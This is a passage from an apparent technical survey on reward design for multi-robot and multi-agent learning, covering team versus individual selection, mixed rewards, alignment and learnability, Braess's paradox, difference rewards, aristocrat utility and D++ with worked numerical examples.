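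Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined this process more closely, using only unrelated robots under individual selection. In one experiment they forced every robot to flash at random, with probability 0.5 at each time step. From the third generation on, the light was significantly brighter near the food than elsewhere, so it carried information about the food's location even though no robot had evolved to signal. After the ninth generation, the robots were reliably attracted to the light.

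When flashing could evolve, this information rose until generation 16 and then fell sharply. After generation 52, robots were less likely to flash near the food than near the poison. By the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never flashed near food, though 11.2 percent flashed for more than half the time they spent there.

The robots did not entirely stop flashing beside the food because selection against flashing weakened. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that flashed there attracted less competition and lost less by it. The study did not test team selection, so the evidence that selecting whole teams would have avoided the problem comes from the 2007 experiment.

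That experiment also shows a weakness of team selection. With the lights disabled, unrelated robots under team selection did worst of the four combinations. Team selection keeps or discards a program based on how the whole team performs, so it can discard a good program in a bad team and copy a bad program in a good one. A robot that learns from a team reward faces the same difficulty.

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) studied how the best combination depends on the task. Teams of ten simulated robots, each a few centimetres in size, pushed tokens to one side of an arena. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large token took at least two. They evolved 100 teams for 300 generations, with 20 runs for each combination and task.

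In a task with only small tokens, each worth a point to the robot that delivered it, unrelated robots under individual selection did best. Part of their advantage was that a team of ten unrelated robots tests ten programs at once, while a team of clones tests one. When the researchers equalised the number of programs and the number of tests per program, clones did equally well. Unrelated robots under team selection came last in both comparisons.

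In a task with only large tokens, every member of the team received a point for each delivery, whether or not it had helped. Clones now did best, by up to 70 percent. Unrelated robots still did worse after the researchers equalised the tests and gave points only to the robots that moved the token. Waibel and colleagues suggest that coordination is harder for an unrelated robot because it has to work with nine different programs and gets new teammates every generation, while a clone works only with copies of itself.

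They conclude that clones are a safe choice when the designer cannot easily estimate how much cooperation a task needs, provided that the task does not reward specialisation. That condition matters because none of their tasks needed a specialist such as a goalkeeper. For clones, it made no significant difference in their experiments whether selection acted on individual robots or on whole teams. Clones can still play different roles if their shared program makes them respond differently to different situations, but they did not test this.

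### Mixing individual and team rewards

A designer can also combine the two rewards, as Waibel and colleagues did in their third task, which had six small tokens and four large ones. A robot received 1 point for each small token it delivered itself and 1 point for each large token that any robot on its team delivered. A small token therefore earned the team of ten 1 point in total, and a large token earned it 10.

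Unrelated robots under individual selection nevertheless collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. In the other three combinations, the robots collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The shared points had little influence under individual selection because every member of the team received them. If two robots bring in a large token while a third brings in a small one, the first two have 1 point each and the third has 2, so the third is more likely to pass on its program.

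The researchers confirmed this by changing only how the 10 points for a large token were divided partway through a run. For 300 generations, the two robots that moved a large token received 5 points each, and unrelated robots under individual selection learned to favour large tokens. The researchers then went back to giving every robot 1 point. By generation 500, the robots favoured small tokens and the team's score had fallen significantly.

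This result does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Selection compares robots with each other, so points that all teammates receive cannot favour one of them over another. A reinforcement learner compares its own actions, so it can learn from a shared point if its action made that point more likely.

For a reinforcement learner, a simple mixed reward is

r_i = (1 − w) × own reward + w × team reward,

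with w between 0 and 1. If the individual rewards add up to the team reward, as in soccer, this is the same as

r_i = own reward + w × the sum of the teammates' rewards.

Adding a team term is then the same as giving weight to teammates' rewards, and the method is sometimes called an altruistic reward. Balch's soccer experiments tested only the two extremes, w = 0 and w = 1.

How large w has to be depends on the task. In the earlier soccer example, staying in goal gives the robot −4 and its teammates 6 in total, while playing forward gives it −0.5 and them −1.5. Staying in goal has the higher reward if −4 + 6w is greater than −0.5 − 1.5w, or w is above about 0.47. In another task, a robot can either bring in two small tokens alone or spend the same time helping with a large one that would otherwise stay where it is. The small tokens earn it 2 points. The large one earns it 1 point and its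 nine teammates 9 in total, so helping is better for the robot if 1 + 9w is greater than 2, or w is above about 0.11. A weight of 0.2 would therefore be enough to make the robot help with the large token, but much too low to keep the soccer robot in goal.

Setting w to 1 would cover both cases, but it brings back the noise of the team reward. If ten robots' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the teammates' part of the mixed reward has 9w² times the variance of the robot's own part, which is 9 times at w = 1 and 0.36 times at w = 0.2. In principle, a designer would want a weight high enough for the useful behaviour to increase the robot's mixed reward, and not much higher. In practice, this weight is hard to calculate because the designer must know beforehand how much reward each behaviour would bring every robot.

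An early experiment by Matarić on three foraging robots shows that mixed rewards can help. As Balch describes it, she rewarded each robot for progress toward its current goal, for repeating what another robot had done, and, through a "vicarious" term, when other robots received rewards. The robots did best with all three terms, and their behaviour did not converge otherwise. This supports giving robots some credit for others' success, but it doesn't show how much weight that credit should have, and the imitation term makes it harder to tell the vicarious term's own contribution.

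In evolution, relatedness has the same function as w. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rB > C, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Floreano and colleagues and Waibel and colleagues tested only unrelated robots (r = 0) and clones (r = 1). Waibel and colleagues cite biological research in which partly related groups overcame the individual cost of cooperation while keeping some genetic variety, and they leave the study of partly related robots to further work.

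*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) applies the same idea to robots that learn by passing information to each other. Such a robot may give up some of its own chance of survival to help those it shares information with. The article also proposes that the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's welfare, the better the swarm performs on the designer's objective. The signalling experiments fit this well, but Balch's collectors do not, because their team reward matched the group's interest almost perfectly and they still brought in fewer objects than robots that learned only from their own deliveries.

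## Testing whether an individual reward serves the team score

Balch trained teams with both rewards to find out which suited each task. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) proposed two properties that a designer can check in a reward without knowing much about the learning algorithm. A reward is aligned if a robot raises its own reward exactly when it raises the team score. Learnability is how strongly a robot's reward depends on its own actions compared with those of the other robots.

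### Ten robots and a passage

Ten robots have to make the same trip. Each can take a long route, which always takes 10 minutes, or a narrow passage, which takes k minutes when k robots use it. The designer wants to minimise the total travel time, and rewards each robot for making its own trip short. With k robots in the passage, the total is k² + 10(10 − k) minutes. The lowest total is 75 minutes, at k = 5, when five robots take 5 minutes each and the other five take 10.

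Suppose k robots are already using the passage and one more switches to it. Its own time goes from 10 to k + 1 minutes, a change of k − 9. It also delays each of the k robots already there by a minute, so the team's total changes by (k − 9) + k = 2k − 9.

| Robots already in the passage | Change in the switching robot's time | Change in the team's total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −9 | 91 |
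| 1 | −8 | −7 | 84 |
| 2 | −7 | −5 | 79 |
| 3 | −6 | −3 | 76 |
| 4 | −5 | −1 | 75 |
| 5 | −4 | +1 | 76 |
| 6 | −3 | +3 | 79 |
| 7 | −2 | +5 | 84 |
| 8 | −1 | +7 | 91 |
| 9 | 0 | +9 | 100 |

The first five robots to enter the passage help themselves and the team. With 5 to 8 robots already there, the next one still saves time for itself but delays the others by more than that in total. Robots that learn from their own travel times therefore keep switching until 9 or 10 are in the passage, since the tenth takes 10 minutes whether or not it switches. The team's total is then 91 minutes with 9 robots in the passage or 100 with 10, and it would also be 100 without the passage.

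### Alignment and its degree

To define alignment formally, let z be the behaviour of the whole team, and let z′ be the same except for what robot i does. Robot i's reward g_i is aligned with the team score G if, for every such pair,

sign[g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] = sign[G(z) − G(z′)].

Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored when this holds for every agent. The comparison includes the later effects of the change but not the other robots' rewards, so a robot with an aligned reward may still lower a teammate's reward, provided the team score does not fall.

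A robot's reward is provably aligned with the team score exactly when, for any fixed behaviour of the other robots, it is an increasing function of that score. The designer can therefore add or subtract any term that depends only on the other robots, which is what makes the difference reward possible.

If every robot has an aligned reward, an equilibrium is a point where no robot can raise the team score by changing its own behaviour. In the passage example, the only equilibrium is the best outcome, with five robots in the passage. In other tasks, an equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Suppose two robots score 10 by moving a crate together and 1 each by fetching boxes, and a robot pushing the crate alone scores nothing. When both fetch boxes, the team scores 2. If one goes to the crate alone, the team score falls to 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even when both receive the team score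 as their reward.

Most individual rewards are aligned in some situations only. The degree of alignment is the share of single-robot changes that move the reward and the team score in the same direction:

degree = (number of pairs with [g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0) / (number of pairs compared).

If every robot in the passage example chooses its route by tossing a coin, the chance that at most four of the other nine are in the passage is exactly one half. The degree of alignment is therefore 50 percent.

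### The tragedy of the commons and Braess's paradox

The crowded passage is a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each user gets the benefit of their own use while most of the harm falls on others. Wolpert and colleagues simulated another. Each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night with y visitors was worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors. One reward they tested divided each night's value equally among its visitors.

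With that reward, an agent gains by moving to any less crowded night, so the agents should spread out until about 24 attend each night. The week is then worth about 3.1, whereas it would be worth about 13.2 if six agents went on each of six nights and the remaining 132 went on the seventh. Averaged over 50 runs, agents with the divided reward did worst. Agents that received the group's total did better, though not as well as those with a difference reward.

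Misaligned rewards can turn an improvement to the system into a loss. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give an example with six travellers and two routes between two towns. Each route has one road that costs each traveller 10x when x travellers use it, and another that costs 50 + x. With three travellers on each route, each traveller's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83. Adding a connecting road, which costs each traveller 10 + x, lets a traveller use both of the 10x roads.

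The first traveller to try the shortcut pays 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, saving 2. But the three travellers on the other route share their 10x road with one more person, and each pays 10 more. The two who stay on the first traveller's old route save 1 each, so the group pays 26 more in total. A traveller on the other route, who pays 93, can then switch to the shortcut and pay 92. After that, nobody can do better by switching alone, and all six pay 92. This is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes every trip slower or more expensive.

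A toll or a law can remove such a conflict. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert give the example of insider-trading laws in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. In the passage example, a toll of k minutes for entering when k others are there would raise the robot's own change from k − 9 to 2k − 9, which equals the team's change.

### Why good for everyone is too weak a condition

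A designer might settle for a simpler condition, that any change that benefits all the robots also benefits the team. Wolpert and Tumer call such a system weakly trivial. This condition is easy to meet, because it holds whenever the team score is the sum of the individual rewards. In the passage example, if every robot's trip gets shorter, the total must get shorter too.

Yet this team can end up at 100 minutes, the worst total possible. No step toward that total benefits every robot, so the condition doesn't rule any out. For example, the sixth robot to enter the passage saves 4 minutes but slows the five already there by 1 minute each. Going back from ten robots to five would save the five that stay 5 minutes each and leave the others' times unchanged. But a robot that leaves alone still takes 10 minutes, so it gains nothing by going first. Balch's individual rewards in soccer also added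 up to the team score, and they didn't prevent a similar conflict.

The condition is useful when agents accept only changes that are certain not to hurt them. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a market where contracts guarantee each trade. If every trader accepts only trades that leave it better off, and the overall score rises with each trader's result, a round of trading cannot lower that score. Robots that learn by trial and error have no such contracts, and each one changes its behaviour whenever doing so raises its own reward, even if its teammates' rewards fall.

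### Learnability

Giving every robot the team score makes alignment automatic, since g_i and G are then the same number. Whether the robots can learn from it depends on learnability, which Wolpert and Tumer define as a ratio:

learnability = (average size of the change in g_i when robot i acts differently and the others do not) / (average size of the change in g_i when the others act differently and robot i does not).

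The top of the fraction is the signal a robot is trying to detect, and the bottom is the noise. Wolpert and Tumer intend the ratio for comparing possible rewards on the same problem, and do not expect it to capture everything that makes learning hard. The noise also depends on what a robot can sense, because a robot that knows how many others are in the passage before it chooses can allow for them.

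Suppose again that the ten robots toss coins and cannot see each other. Under the team reward, one robot switching routes changes the total by 2.5 minutes on average, while new tosses by the other nine change it by 3.0, so learnability is about 0.8. If a robot in the passage is rewarded for its own time, its switch changes that time by 4.5 minutes and the others' new tosses change it by 1.7, so learnability is about 2.7. If 100 robots share the passage and the long route takes 100 minutes, the team reward's learnability falls to about 0.25.

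This decline is typical of large teams. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, consider algorithms that adjust each agent's policy in the direction that seems to raise the shared reward. They give the variance of one agent's estimate of that direction as approximately

σ²_self + (N − 1) σ²_others,

where N is the number of agents. If the two variances are equal, other agents account for 99 percent of the noise in a team of 100. An algorithm can average more trials to compensate, but *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the number of estimates it needs then grows with the team. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) offers a proof that, in the limit of a very large team, the shared reward carries no information about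 one agent's actions. The proof assumes that the agents start with random policies.

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the difficulty is not just a weakness of particular algorithms. In their problem, each of n agents has two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, and the learning algorithm is told only the average over all agents. This average can take n + 1 different values. After m trials the algorithm has therefore seen one of at most (n + 1)^m possible records, and it can produce at most that many different policies. When m is small, these are too few to include a good policy for every possible arrangement of right and wrong actions. To guarantee a result within 0.05 of the best score, the algorithm needs at least

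m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials. Bagnell and Ng illustrate this with 100,000 traffic lights, which they say might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. The formula itself guarantees only that the number is at least about 2,780, which is still more than seven years. An agent that sees its own reward in this problem needs at most two trials, one for each action.

For networks in which agents also affect their neighbours, Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of n if the algorithm can use the individual rewards. They assume that the designer knows which agents affect each other, that each has a limited number of neighbours, and that the agents explore enough. Their algorithm uses the individual rewards to build a model of the whole system, then looks for the policy with the highest team total. This avoids the conflict of interest that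 arises when each agent pursues its own reward, but finding the best joint policy takes a lot of computation.

### Why the two properties conflict

A reward is perfectly learnable when it depends only on the robot's own action, but the value of that action to the team usually depends on what the other robots are doing. Wolpert and Tumer give an example in which one agent chooses a number x, another chooses a number y, and the team score is xy. A reward that simply rises with x is easy for the first agent to learn from. It is aligned with the team score when y is positive, but when y is negative, every increase in the reward lowers the team score.

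A robot in the passage example that was always rewarded for entering would face the same problem, since entering helps the team only when fewer than five others are there. Making the reward depend on the other robots can correct this, but it also adds noise from their actions. The conflict disappears if the team score is a sum of independent contributions, as in Bagnell and Ng's problem with two actions and, nearly, in Balch's collecting task.

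Wolpert and Tumer conclude that designers must usually accept a high degree of both properties instead of perfection in either. They recommend putting more weight on alignment as learning approaches an equilibrium, so that the team does not settle on behaviour that gives a poor team score. The passage example supports this advice, because rewarding short trips does no harm while the passage is nearly empty but keeps robots entering after they should have stopped.

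In their work on routing data through networks, Wolpert and Tumer sometimes make the opposite trade. They leave some real but minor effects of an agent's choice out of its reward if including them would add more noise than useful information. The reward is then no longer exactly aligned, but they expect the agents to do better with it than with the team reward.

### Estimating both by sampling

A designer with a simulator can estimate alignment and learnability before any robot is trained. The designer draws a situation at random, changes one robot's action, and recalculates that robot's reward and the team score. The share of cases in which both change in the same direction estimates the degree of alignment. The average size of the change in the reward is the numerator of the learnability ratio. To get the denominator, the designer returns to the original situation, keeps the robot's action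 fixed, redraws the other robots' actions, and again averages the size of the change in that robot's reward. With 1,000 independent samples, an alignment estimate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

*Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) presents a method that plots how well a reward coordinates the agents against how hard it is to learn from. The method uses only the task and the reward, so a poor learning algorithm cannot make a good reward look bad. Agogino and Tumer tested it on simulated teams of rovers that did not always move as intended. In the harder of two versions of the task, it found good rewards about a hundred times faster than running full simulations. They still regard the trained team's performance as the best indicator of whether a reward is suitable.

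The estimate depends on which situations the designer samples. In the passage example, alignment is 50 percent if each robot enters with probability 0.5, 99.9 percent if the probability is 0.1, and below 0.1 percent if it is 0.9. A designer who sampled only a quiet passage would approve the reward, and the robots would then learn behaviour that leads to the crowded states where it fails. It is safer to sample again from situations that partly trained robots reach, although this gives up some of the time saved by not training.

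The degree of alignment also counts every disagreement equally, whether it delays the team by a minute or wrecks a robot. A reward can agree with the team score in 99 percent of samples and still be dangerous if the remaining 1 percent includes a large gain for one robot that badly hurts the team, because learning moves the robot toward such gains. Recording how much the team loses in each disagreement, as well as how often disagreements occur, would reveal some of these cases, but rare ones may never appear in the sample.

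Changing one robot at a time cannot reveal that two robots should both leave their boxes and move the crate. A comparison over a single time step also misses delayed effects. Wolpert and Tumer show that even if all routers cooperate to minimise the cost of current traffic, the average cost over time can be higher than necessary, because current routes affect later traffic. To detect such effects, the designer has to run each altered situation forward until they have occurred, and make assumptions about how the other robots will respond.

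## Rewarding each robot for the difference it makes

In the passage example, a toll equal to the delay a robot causes the others brings its reward into line with the team score. The difference reward does the same without anyone having to work out the toll. It is the team score minus what the score would have been if the robot had been absent, or had taken some fixed action instead:

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z_−i, c_i).

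Here z is the behaviour of the whole team, z_−i is the behaviour of every robot except i, and c_i is whatever the designer substitutes for robot i's action.

The proof of alignment takes one line. The subtracted term does not depend on what robot i does, so if i changes its action and the others keep theirs,

D_i(z) − D_i(z′) = G(z) − G(z′).

The reward changes by exactly as much as the team score, whereas alignment only requires the two to change in the same direction.

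Suppose k of the ten robots are in the passage. Removing one of them from the record saves its own k minutes and one minute for each of the other k − 1, so its difference reward is −(2k − 1). Removing a robot on the long route saves 10 minutes, so that robot's reward is −10. The fifth robot to enter the passage gets −9, which is better than the −10 it would get on the long route. A sixth would get −11 and does better to stay out, so the team settles on the best total, 75 minutes.

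Wolpert and colleagues called this reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. They keep the other robots' recorded actions, blank out one robot's, and apply the formula for the team score again. Unlike the film, this calculation ignores how the others would have behaved differently, so the altered record may describe something that could never happen. The designer needs a full record and a formula for the score, but no model of how the robots or their surroundings react.

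### What to put in the robot's place

The choice of fixed action doesn't affect alignment. Tumer and colleagues give the example of a robot with three possible actions, whose choice is written as a list of three numbers. If it takes the third action, the list is (0, 0, 1). The designer can replace this with (0, 0, 0), which removes the robot, or with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which represents a robot taking a third of each action. No real robot could do that, but the formula can still produce a score for it.

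The choice affects how much noise from the other robots remains in the reward. In the passage example, let k now be the number of other robots in the passage, so that entering improves the team score by 9 − 2k compared with staying out. If the designer subtracts the average of the scores for the two routes, a robot gets half of 9 − 2k for entering and minus half of it for staying out. When all ten robots choose routes by coin toss, switching a robot's route changes this reward by 2.5 minutes on average, the same as for the team reward. New tosses by the other nine change it by 1.7 minutes, compared with 3.0 for the team reward, so learnability is about 1.5 instead of 0.8. With 100 robots and a long route of 100 minutes, learnability is still about 1.4 for this reward but falls to about 0.25 for the team reward.

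A refinement is to weight the average by how likely the robot is to choose each action. This gives the aristocrat utility:

AU_i(z) = G(z) − E[G, given what the other robots do].

Tumer and colleagues report that, under mild approximations, aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any difference reward. However, the expected score it uses depends on the robot's own action probabilities, which change as the robot learns. If the robot enters the passage with probability p and k other robots are in it, its reward is (1 − p)(9 − 2k) for entering and −p(9 − 2k) for staying out. With nobody else in the passage and p at 0.5, the reward for entering is 4.5. Once the robot has learned to enter 95 percent of the time, the reward for entering falls to 0.45, although entering helps the team just as much. The robot then learns from the new reward, which may change its probabilities again. If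 the designer keeps using the old probabilities, the reward is fixed and aligned, but it is no longer the aristocrat utility of the robot's actual behaviour.

A designer can avoid averaging the scores of all a robot's actions by evaluating the score once, for a robot that takes the average action. In the passage example, the two results always differ by the same quarter of a minute, so a robot would learn the same thing from either. This may not hold for other scores. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* recommends the wonderful life utility because it is easier to evaluate, is still aligned, and is usually much more learnable than the team reward.

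### The bar problem

In the bar problem, a night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6). Equal sharing spreads the 168 agents evenly, with 24 on each night, for a weekly total of about 3.1. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The seventh night is then worth almost nothing, but the weekly total is about 13.2.

Few people would volunteer for the seventh night. Whether an agent stays there depends on its reward. The difference reward for attending a night with y visitors is the value of that night minus its value with y − 1 visitors. Starting from the best arrangement, a single agent can make three kinds of move:

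| Move | Difference reward before | after | Equal share before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the crowded night to a night with six | 0.000 | −0.027 | 0.000 | 0.311 |
| From a night with six to the crowded night | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.000 |
| From a night with six to another night with six | 0.034 | −0.027 | 0.368 | 0.311 |

Any agent that moves to another night is worse off under the difference reward. With equal sharing, all 132 agents on the crowded night would gain by leaving, so the arrangement does not last. An agent that leaves for a night with six others receives 0.311 but lowers that night's value by 0.027, because the six already there together lose more than the newcomer receives.

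The even spread, by contrast, is unstable under the difference reward. With 24 agents on every night, each agent's reward is −0.058, since its night would be better without it. An agent that moves to another night gets −0.052, because it joins 24 others instead of staying with 23, and an extra visitor does less harm in a larger crowd. The first agent to move gains slightly, the next gains more by following it, and the crowd collects on one night. The best arrangement is the only equilibrium, except that the crowd can collect on any of the nights.

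Wolpert and colleagues tested whether learning agents would find the optimum. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each of the seven nights and usually picked a night with a high estimate, experimenting less as time went on. On average over 50 runs, agents with the difference reward reached the optimum. Agents with the team reward also reached it, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. With the equally divided reward, the results got worse as the agents learned.

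In another version, only one night had value. Agents trained on the team reward then took 1,250 weeks to reach the optimum, more than four times as long as those trained on the difference reward. Equal sharing gives every agent a reason to attend the one valuable night, but that night is worth almost nothing when 168 people attend.

All three rewards used the same learning settings, so some tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed. The order is still what one would expect from the two tests. The team reward and the difference reward have the same equilibria, but an agent's own effect on the team reward is hard to distinguish from the effects of 167 others' choices. The difference reward also requires less information here, because an agent only has to know the attendance on its own night, while the team reward requires the attendance on all seven.

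### Tokens on a grid

Tumer and colleagues tried the same rewards on agents that had to learn sequences of moves, whereas a bar visit is a single decision. The agents walked around a grid collecting tokens worth between 0 and 1, and each token disappeared once an agent picked it up. The team score was the total value collected in an episode. In one experiment, 10 agents had 10 steps on a 10 × 10 grid, and in another, 100 agents had 32 steps on a 32 × 32 grid.

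Agents rewarded for their own tokens did worse than agents moving at random, because they all headed for the most valuable tokens. Results with this reward were acceptable in very small teams but worsened quickly as teams grew. Agents given the team reward did better but learned slowly, especially in the team of 100. The difference reward, which subtracts the score the team would get with the agent removed from the team's actual score, gave almost optimal results in the team of ten.

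The aristocrat utility did about as well, but not better. With four moves and ten steps, an agent has just over a million possible sequences, too many to average over accurately. The researchers therefore averaged only over the four moves available at the latest step and treated them as equally likely. This removed the problem of changing probabilities, but it also removed any advantage the full version might have had.

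A small example of theirs shows how the difference reward handles timing. Two agents have two steps each, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 1 can reach only the 10, on its second step. Agent 2 can reach the 10 on its first step or the 5 on its second. If agent 2 is rewarded for its own tokens, it takes the 10, agent 1 finds nothing, and the team scores 10.

Under the difference reward, agent 2 gets 10 for its first step and −10 for its second, because agent 1 walks onto the same square on the second step and would have found the token still there. Agent 2's total is therefore 0. If it went for the token worth 5 instead, it would earn 5 and the team would score 15.

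### Rovers that observe

Agogino and Tumer moved to continuous terrain in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems* (2004). Simulated rovers drove around a 100-by-115-unit area, observing points of interest. An observation was worth the point's value divided by the squared distance, with a minimum distance of 5 units, and only the closest rover's observation counted at each time step. Each rover evolved its own set of ten small neural networks, which turned eight sensor readings into a movement.

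The researchers compared the team score with the difference reward and with a reward that scored each rover as if it were alone. Suppose a point is worth 100 and two rovers observe it, from squared distances of 25 and 50. The team scores 100/25 = 4, from the closer observation. Scored as if alone, the rovers get 4 and 2, which total more than the team score. The difference reward gives the closer rover 4 − 2 = 2, since the team would still score 2 without it, and gives the farther rover nothing. If both were equally close, both would get nothing, because removing either one would leave the team score unchanged. Difference rewards therefore need not add up to the team score, so they are not shares of it.

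In the simplest scenario, with ten rovers and fixed points, rovers scored as if they were alone did better early in training than rovers given the team score, apparently because driving toward a valuable point is easy to learn. But their results stayed flat, and the rovers given the team score eventually overtook them. Rovers given the difference reward beat both by a wide margin. They also did best when each observation reduced a point's value, and when 30 rovers faced 30 points that changed place and value in every episode. Across the experiments, agent-specific rewards outperformed the team score by up to 600 percent.

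This assumes that the designer can calculate the score for something that did not happen. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) tested the assumption in a rover task. Rovers that learned from exact difference rewards always ended up with good policies. When a neural network had to learn the reward function from experience, the policies were sometimes worse, probably because the network was not accurate enough. A difference between two estimates is sensitive to errors in both, and the network also has to become accurate before the rovers settle on poor policies. With physical robots, obtaining the information needed for the calculation is a further problem.

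*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same subtraction outside robotics, to train teams of language models. It compares the joint result with the result after removing one agent. It does not score every possible subset of the team, which would take far more computation. It also requires that the comparison case not depend on the removed agent's action, which is the condition the alignment proof uses.

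### When other robots copy the choice

The one-line proof holds the other robots' actions fixed. If they respond to robot i within the same episode, the subtracted term can depend on i's action. Wolpert and colleagues showed this with a version of the bar problem in which every "leader" has two "followers" that always attend on the same night as their leader.

Suppose a leader and its two followers score 10 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday. The formula removes the leader's action and gives the followers 9 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. The leader's difference reward is then 1 for Monday and 4 for Tuesday, so it learns to choose Tuesday, the worse day for the team. The error arises because the formula counts the followers' Monday score as achievable without the leader, although they would never have attended on Monday without it.

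The remedy is to treat the three as one unit, blanking out all their actions together and giving each of them the resulting reward. If the score is 0 without them, they each get 10 for Monday and 4 for Tuesday. Wolpert and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds such units by looking for agents whose past choices are correlated. On a scoring rule designed to be as misleading as possible, agents in randomly chosen groups of three did badly and got worse. When the algorithm regrouped them after 500 weeks, their results quickly rose to the optimum. The groups were easy to find, however, because the followers copied their leaders perfectly and every group had exactly three members.

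### Tasks that need several robots at once

A difference reward can be perfectly aligned with the team's score and still give a robot nothing to learn from. Suppose a point of interest counts only if three rovers observe it together. Removing a rover that arrives alone would not change the score, so its reward is 0. The second rover to arrive also gets 0. When a third arrives, each of the three gets the full value.

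This may almost never happen by chance. Suppose each of 12 rovers is near a given point a tenth of the time, independently of the others. If the point needs three rovers, the chance that exactly two others are there when one arrives is about 21 percent. If it needs six, the chance that exactly five others are there is about 0.25 percent. The team reward does not help, since it is also 0 until enough rovers arrive.

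Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed adding imaginary partners instead of removing the robot:

D++(i, n) = [G(z with n copies of robot i added) − G(z)] / n.

The procedure tries different numbers of copies until one produces a reward. It also computes the ordinary difference reward and gives the robot the larger of the two rewards, so the robot still gets credit once enough real partners are present.

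In the earlier example, two robots score 10 by moving a crate together and 1 each by fetching boxes. When both are fetching boxes, neither the team reward nor the difference reward gives either robot a reason to go to the crate alone, but D++ does. A robot alone at the crate could move it if a copy of it were there too, so D++ gives it a reward of 10 instead of 1. Once it is there, the other robot's ordinary difference reward for joining is also 10, and the team moves the crate.

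In simulations with 12 rovers and 10 points, where each point needed three or six rovers at once, Rahmattalabi and colleagues found that D++ outperformed both the team score and the difference reward. D++ also outperformed both with mixed teams of nine rovers, where each point needed several types of rover. For the mixed teams, the researchers plotted results against the number of times each method had to calculate the team score, which is a fair comparison because D++ needs extra calculations for its copies.

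However, D++ is no longer aligned. Suppose the crate needs three robots and the team has only two. Each robot beside the crate is one partner short, so D++ gives it a reward of 10 for waiting there, compared with 1 for fetching a box. Both robots wait, and the team scores 0 instead of 2. A designer who uses D++ has to make sure that real robots can take the place of the hypothetical partners it adds.

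Copies are also the wrong partners when a task needs different kinds of robot. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer let each rover learn which types of partner to imagine. Each rover counts how often each type has produced a reward and favours the types that have worked, but still occasionally tries others. With 10 rovers and 18 points that needed three rovers each, this did over 40 percent better than picking partner types at random. It stayed ahead with up to 15 types, while the random method quickly got worse.

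In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) try to improve exploration so that robots are more likely to meet in the right place. They add a bonus that compares how likely a rover's current observation is, given what its teammates observe, with how likely its previous observation would be in its place. The comparison therefore assumes that the rover's observation stayed the same, instead of that the rover was absent, and it concerns what the team has explored, not what it has scored.

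The paper's explanation and its algorithm do not quite match. According to the explanation, a rover gets a larger bonus when its observation fits the team's joint behaviour better than the previous one would. But the algorithm reverses the sign, so a less familiar observation gets a larger bonus. In the rover task, the bonus also depends on the value of a point, and a rover receives it on coming within range of that point. This gives a lone rover a signal that it has found something, which the team reward does not provide.

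The hardest tests had a single distant point and teams of three to six rovers, all of which had to be there at once. Rovers that each explored for variety in their own observations failed to observe the point, but rovers with the new bonus learned to observe it. Other tests had two points and teams of 6, 8 or 10 rovers, of which 3, 4 or 5 had to meet. Exploring separately did moderately well in these tests, and the new bonus did better. Aydeniz and colleagues did not compare the bonus with the difference reward or D++, so it is unclear which a designer should try first. They also expect their likelihood estimates to become less accurate in larger teams.

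*Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues, 2026) adds the bonus to the whole team's score instead. In one experiment, nearby points were worth 1 and needed one rover, while distant points were worth 3 and needed two. The evolutionary algorithm searched for a range of good compromises between scoring early and scoring over the whole episode. Rewarding teams for covering more varied positions improved the standard measure of that range by 48 percent, a result the researchers describe as preliminary. Since every member shares the bonus, it helps a team find the distant points, but a rover can't learn from it whether its own move helped.

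### How bad an equilibrium can be

Even when every robot gets a clear signal, an aligned reward does not determine which equilibrium the team reaches. Suppose robot 1 can cover place A or place B, each worth 1, and robot 2 can cover A or a worthless place C. If robot 1 covers A and robot 2 covers C, the team scores 1. Robot 1 gains nothing by switching to B, and robot 2 gains nothing by joining robot 1 at A, so this is an equilibrium under the difference reward. The team could score 2 with robot 1 at B and robot 2 at A.

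A robot that switches at random between equally good options would eventually escape. But if A is worth 1.01 and C is worth 0.01, each robot strictly prefers to stay. The team then scores 1.02 out of a possible 2.01.

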